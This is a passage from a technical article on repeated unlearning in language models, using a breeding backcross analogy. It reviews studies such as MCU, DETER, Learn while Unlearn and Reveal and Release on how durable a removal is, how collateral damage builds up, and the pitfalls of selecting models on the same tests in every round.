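Going back to the original weights limits how much damage can build up. Suppose each removal step adds damage *d*. If the developer always continues from the last model and the damage simply adds up, ten rounds do 10*d*. If the developer instead halves the existing damage between removals, as a backcross halves the donor's share, the damage just after the *t*-th removal is

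$$D_t = d\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{2^{\,t-1}}\right) = 2d\left(1 - 2^{-t}\right)$$

This never reaches 2*d*, no matter how many rounds there are. But it helps only if the developer can restore damaged weights without weakening the removal. Copying blocks might achieve that, but averaging does not.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning*, start again from the original for every request. They work with models that handle images and text. For each request they train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a layer's weights from $W_0$ to $W_0 + \Delta W_t$. After *s* requests, the layer's weights are

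$$W = W_0 + \alpha\,\text{Merge}(\Delta W_1, \dots, \Delta W_s)$$

where α sets the overall strength. When another request arrives, the researchers train one more adapter on the original model and merge the whole collection again. No adapter is ever trained on a damaged model.

The edits still interact after merging. When Wang and colleagues left out the adapter for one unlearning request and merged the others, the model still partly forgot the material in that request. Such overlap can strengthen a removal, but edits can also cancel each other or damage retained knowledge. Their method, Merging for Continual Unlearning (MCU), therefore keeps only the strongest directions of each edit and limits unusually large values. It then adjusts the directions to reduce cancellation and adds the edits together.

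The table gives Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on questions about images after 100 requests. MMUnlearner is an unlearning method designed for this type of model, and GA-Diff combines gradient ascent with training on retain examples.

| Method | Material to forget | Material to keep |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 89.1% | 88.1% |
| MMUnlearner, applied successively | 33.3% | 42.7% |
| GA-Diff, applied successively | 25.3% | 45.5% |
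| MCU, merging GA-Diff adapters | 28.7% | 75.6% |

MCU kept far more accuracy than MMUnlearner and forgot slightly more. The comparison with GA-Diff is more informative because MCU's adapters came from GA-Diff, so both used the same underlying removal method. Starting from the original model and merging the adapters kept accuracy 30 percentage points higher than GA-Diff, with only slightly less forgetting.

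With MCU, accuracy on material to keep still fell from 91.6% after ten requests to 75.6% after 100, presumably because each request adds another edit to the sum. On another model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, MCU retained only 3.3 points more accuracy than MMUnlearner.

MCU merges edits, much as a breeder might transfer several genes in separate programmes and then combine the finished lines. It is not a backcross, because it does not alternate crossing and selection. A developer who wants to remove one capability could adapt MCU by making several independent edits that each remove it, then averaging them. As in Branch-and-Merge, averaging would shrink random damage that differs from edit to edit but keep the needed change, which all the edits share, at full strength. It would not reduce damage common to all the edits. If removing "Paris" always harms the model's grasp of the word "capital", the averaged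 edit will harm it too. Wang and colleagues did not test this use of merging.

The choice of model to go back to also matters. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) describes an unlearning method that uses earlier saved copies of a model. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on TOFU's invented authors, then on general web text, then on the authors again. The method came close to the ideal result when it used a copy saved before the model had seen any of the authors, and did consistently worse with copies saved later. This favours a clean recurrent parent over the original model. For knowledge learned in pretraining, however, a developer is unlikely to have a capable copy from before the first exposure, because the relevant documents are scattered through the training text.

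### Alternating removal with ordinary training

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) put the removal steps inside pretraining. They trained models from scratch on educational web pages, after filtering out the most medical 20% of the text. They used the most medical quarter of the filtered-out text as the forget set. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step of gradient ascent on the forget set. Each removal was therefore small, and ordinary training could start repairing any damage to other abilities immediately.

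They then fine-tuned the finished models on medical papers until each predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how much text this took, as a multiple of the amount for document filtering alone.

| Weights in the model | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU once | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 1.5 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
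| 521 million | 1.5 | 1.4 | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 2.2 | 1.5 | 20.4 |

RMU used as many medical tokens as DETER, but used them all after pretraining. Spreading the removal out therefore seems to make it much more durable. However, the two methods also use different removal losses, so timing may not explain the whole difference in durability.

Before fine-tuning, the largest RMU model appeared to have unlearned more medical knowledge than DETER. Its loss on medical questions was 4.69 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 4.09 for DETER. Its loss on biology had also risen more, by 1.13 compared with 0.59. A developer who chose between the two by medical scores alone would have picked the RMU model, which was worse at biology and whose medical knowledge was easier to restore.

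Alternation can also go wrong if removal and ordinary training share the running averages of past gradients kept by the optimizer, the program that turns gradients into weight changes. Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for the two. When they used a shared set in their smallest model, the loss on medical papers rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47. That looks like a far stronger removal, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing the averages also raised the loss on biology papers by 25.60 instead of 0.57.

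The timing of removal mattered less in larger models. In small models, removal was hardest to reverse if it began 60% of the way through pretraining. In a model with 521 million weights, starting at the beginning kept about 85% of that resistance to reversal and did less harm to the model's knowledge of biology. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a model may first need to develop distinct representations of medicine and related subjects, and that larger models may do so sooner.

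The largest DETER model needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to match the unfiltered model on medical papers, about twenty times the roughly 0.1 million needed after filtering alone. That is still only about 0.01% of what it had seen in pretraining, and anyone able to fine-tune the model could train on that much. The recovery was incomplete, since the DETER model still did worse than the filtered one on medical questions after considerably more fine-tuning. The multiples may not carry over to other setups. In Rathi and Radford's largest model, retraining took about nine times as long after removing medical tokens as after filtering documents, but it took only about twice as long in the DETER experiments.

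In breeding terms, the filtered text is like a clean recurrent parent, because training on it restores useful abilities and brings back little medical knowledge. When Glarou and Jaggi left the medical documents in the ordinary training text, removal still made retraining harder, but the model lost more general ability. However, DETER has no selection, and it works only during pretraining, so it can't help a developer with a finished model.

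### Returning to the same target

In most studies of successive rounds, each round removes something new, whereas backcrossing keeps the same target throughout. Keeping one target could make repetition safer, because the amount to remove is limited and later rounds can be gentler. It could also make repetition more dangerous, because each round acts on parts of the model that the previous round has already weakened, which is how cascading degradation begins.

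In one test similar to this case, Wuerkaixi and colleagues split the text of three Harry Potter books into three rounds. Because the books share characters and settings, each round weakened the model's memory of the next book. With two versions of NPO, the model lost all the useful ability the researchers measured, while with ALKN it kept between two thirds and three quarters of it.

The fixes for successive requests may not suit repeated rounds on a single target. FIT would tend to skip a second round because its text resembles that of the first. The orthogonal projection would block most of a second round because the forget set's activations would already lie in the protected directions. The projection might be more useful in the other half of a backcross, where the developer restores original weights and wants to preserve the removal, but nobody appears to have tried this.

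Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learn while Unlearn*, repeat removal on a fixed target, a set of 128 passages that a model has memorised. Each pass applies gradient ascent to these passages and trains the model on similar passages that it should keep. A further loss term keeps its predictions on the similar passages close to the original model's. After each pass, the researchers ask the model to continue every target passage and remove from the set any that it no longer reproduces, to avoid further removal steps on text it has already forgotten.

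The process took 29 passes on average for a version of GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion weights. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better, rose only from 18.7 to 19.3. Plain gradient ascent took two passes and raised it above 10,000. So the number of rounds matters less than what happens in each one. It is unclear how much of the benefit came from dropping forgotten passages, because the ablation removed only the protective training.

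Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal and Release*, come closer to a backcross by alternating removal and repair on one target. They prompt Llama 3 to produce its own examples of the unwanted ability, train a "forget" adapter on them and subtract it. They then train a "retain" adapter on the damaged model and add it, before training and subtracting a new forget adapter. If $F_i$ and $R_i$ are the two kinds of adapter, the weights after *t* rounds are

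$$\theta_t = \theta_0 - \mu_0 F_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(\lambda_i R_i - \mu_i F_i\right)$$

A rule sets the multiplier for each step. A subtraction should remove at least 90% of the remaining unwanted ability, or at least reduce it by more than it reduces useful ability. An addition should restore useful ability to at least 95% of its level at the start of the round.

In one test, the model had to lose the ability to pick out people's names in a text but keep the ability to pick out organisations, concepts, places and dates. Scores run from 0 to 1.

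| Stage | People (to forget) | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| After the first subtraction | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| After three rounds | 0.14 | 0.49 |

This is the pattern a backcross is meant to produce. The first removal damaged everything near the target, and the later rounds repaired the damage while removing more of the target. But the retain adapters learned from examples of the same four categories that the test measures, and the final model beat the original on them. The repair therefore involved some new teaching, and the result doesn't show whether abilities outside the retain set recovered, which are the ones the original weights might restore.

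A test on toxic language shows why removal may have to follow every repair. The model's toxicity score fell from 0.73 to 0.34 after the first subtraction, rose to 0.47 when the researchers added the retain adapter to repair the model, and fell to 0.30 after the second subtraction. The repair brought back about a third of the toxicity that the first subtraction had removed, much as each cross to a Dalmatian brings back the disease allele. The final model was less toxic and better at predicting ordinary text than the model after the first subtraction.

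The forget and retain adapters had seemed almost independent. Xie and colleagues measured the overlap between the adapters' eight main directions at below 0.05, compared with about 0.35 for identical directions. The repair still revived some of the toxicity, so small overlap in the weights does not guarantee small overlap in behaviour. Belieni and colleagues similarly note that in ALKN every input passes through the whole network, so edits to different weights can still affect the same answers.

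Alternation helped less when the goal was to remove programming ability and keep mathematical ability. The share of programming problems solved fell from 69% to 0.3%, but the mathematics score also fell, from 74% to 65%. A single subtraction, using an adapter trained on outside data, gave nearly the same scores in both subjects.

Xie and colleagues also compared harsh rounds, which removed at least 90% of the remaining programming ability, with gentler rounds that aimed to remove 60%. The gentler version needed more rounds and ended with about the same balance of programming and mathematical ability. In this case, the extra rounds made up for the gentler removal but did not produce a better model.

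Neither of these projects tested relearning, and neither checks a candidate against the original model and undoes a failed round, as Chen, Gong and colleagues do in *Not Every Change Is Necessary*. Repeated rounds on one target can improve a finished model's scores, but no published experiment seems to show that they make the removal deeper.

### Selecting on the same tests in every round

The more candidates a developer tests, the more likely it is that one passes by mistake. In the earlier example of copying blocks, three rounds with 146 candidates each require 438 tests. Suppose that all 438 candidates still have the harmful capability and that the test wrongly passes 1 in 100 of them, independently. The chance of at least one false pass is

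$$1 - 0.99^{438} \approx 98.8\%$$

and the developer should expect about four. A test that is reliable enough for judging one model may be useless for searching through hundreds. In practice the errors would not be independent, because related models tend to share the same hidden knowledge. A blind spot in the test could then let a whole family of candidates through.

Using a test to decide when to stop training also makes its score less informative. Tang and colleagues ended training once the average score for extracting the target passages fell below 4.99% and a second condition was met. Their three model sizes finished at 4.4%, 4.7% and 4.5%, figures that mostly reflect where they set the threshold. They say such measures are unsuitable as the only evaluation, and they add ratings by people and GPT-4. However, the raters judged whether the new text was coherent and different from the original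 passage, so they could not have detected knowledge that the model still had but did not express.

Tests of useful ability have the same weakness. When Xu and colleagues removed the adaptive choice of algorithm from FIT, the model scored 62.4% on MMLU after 300 requests, compared with 66.0% for the clean comparison model, but only 14.1% on school mathematics problems, compared with 58.8%. A developer who selected on MMLU in every round could have approved a model whose mathematics score had dropped by about three quarters. The survey by Xu and colleagues also concludes that broad scores can miss local damage and that a removal that seems successful can fail recovery tests.

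Models with similar scores on the removed subject can also differ in how deeply it was removed. Selection on WMDP alone would not have distinguished the matched models in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, although they recovered at different speeds. The differences appeared under further training and when the researchers steered the models' activations without changing any weights.

More thorough testing in each round would help, but the work grows with the number of rounds and candidates. Xu and colleagues warn in their survey that even when an update takes few resources, verifying the accumulated result may still take too many. The developer can also run out of tests reserved for the final candidate. If the final model fails one of these tests and the developer makes another model, the failed test has helped select that model, which then needs a new test.
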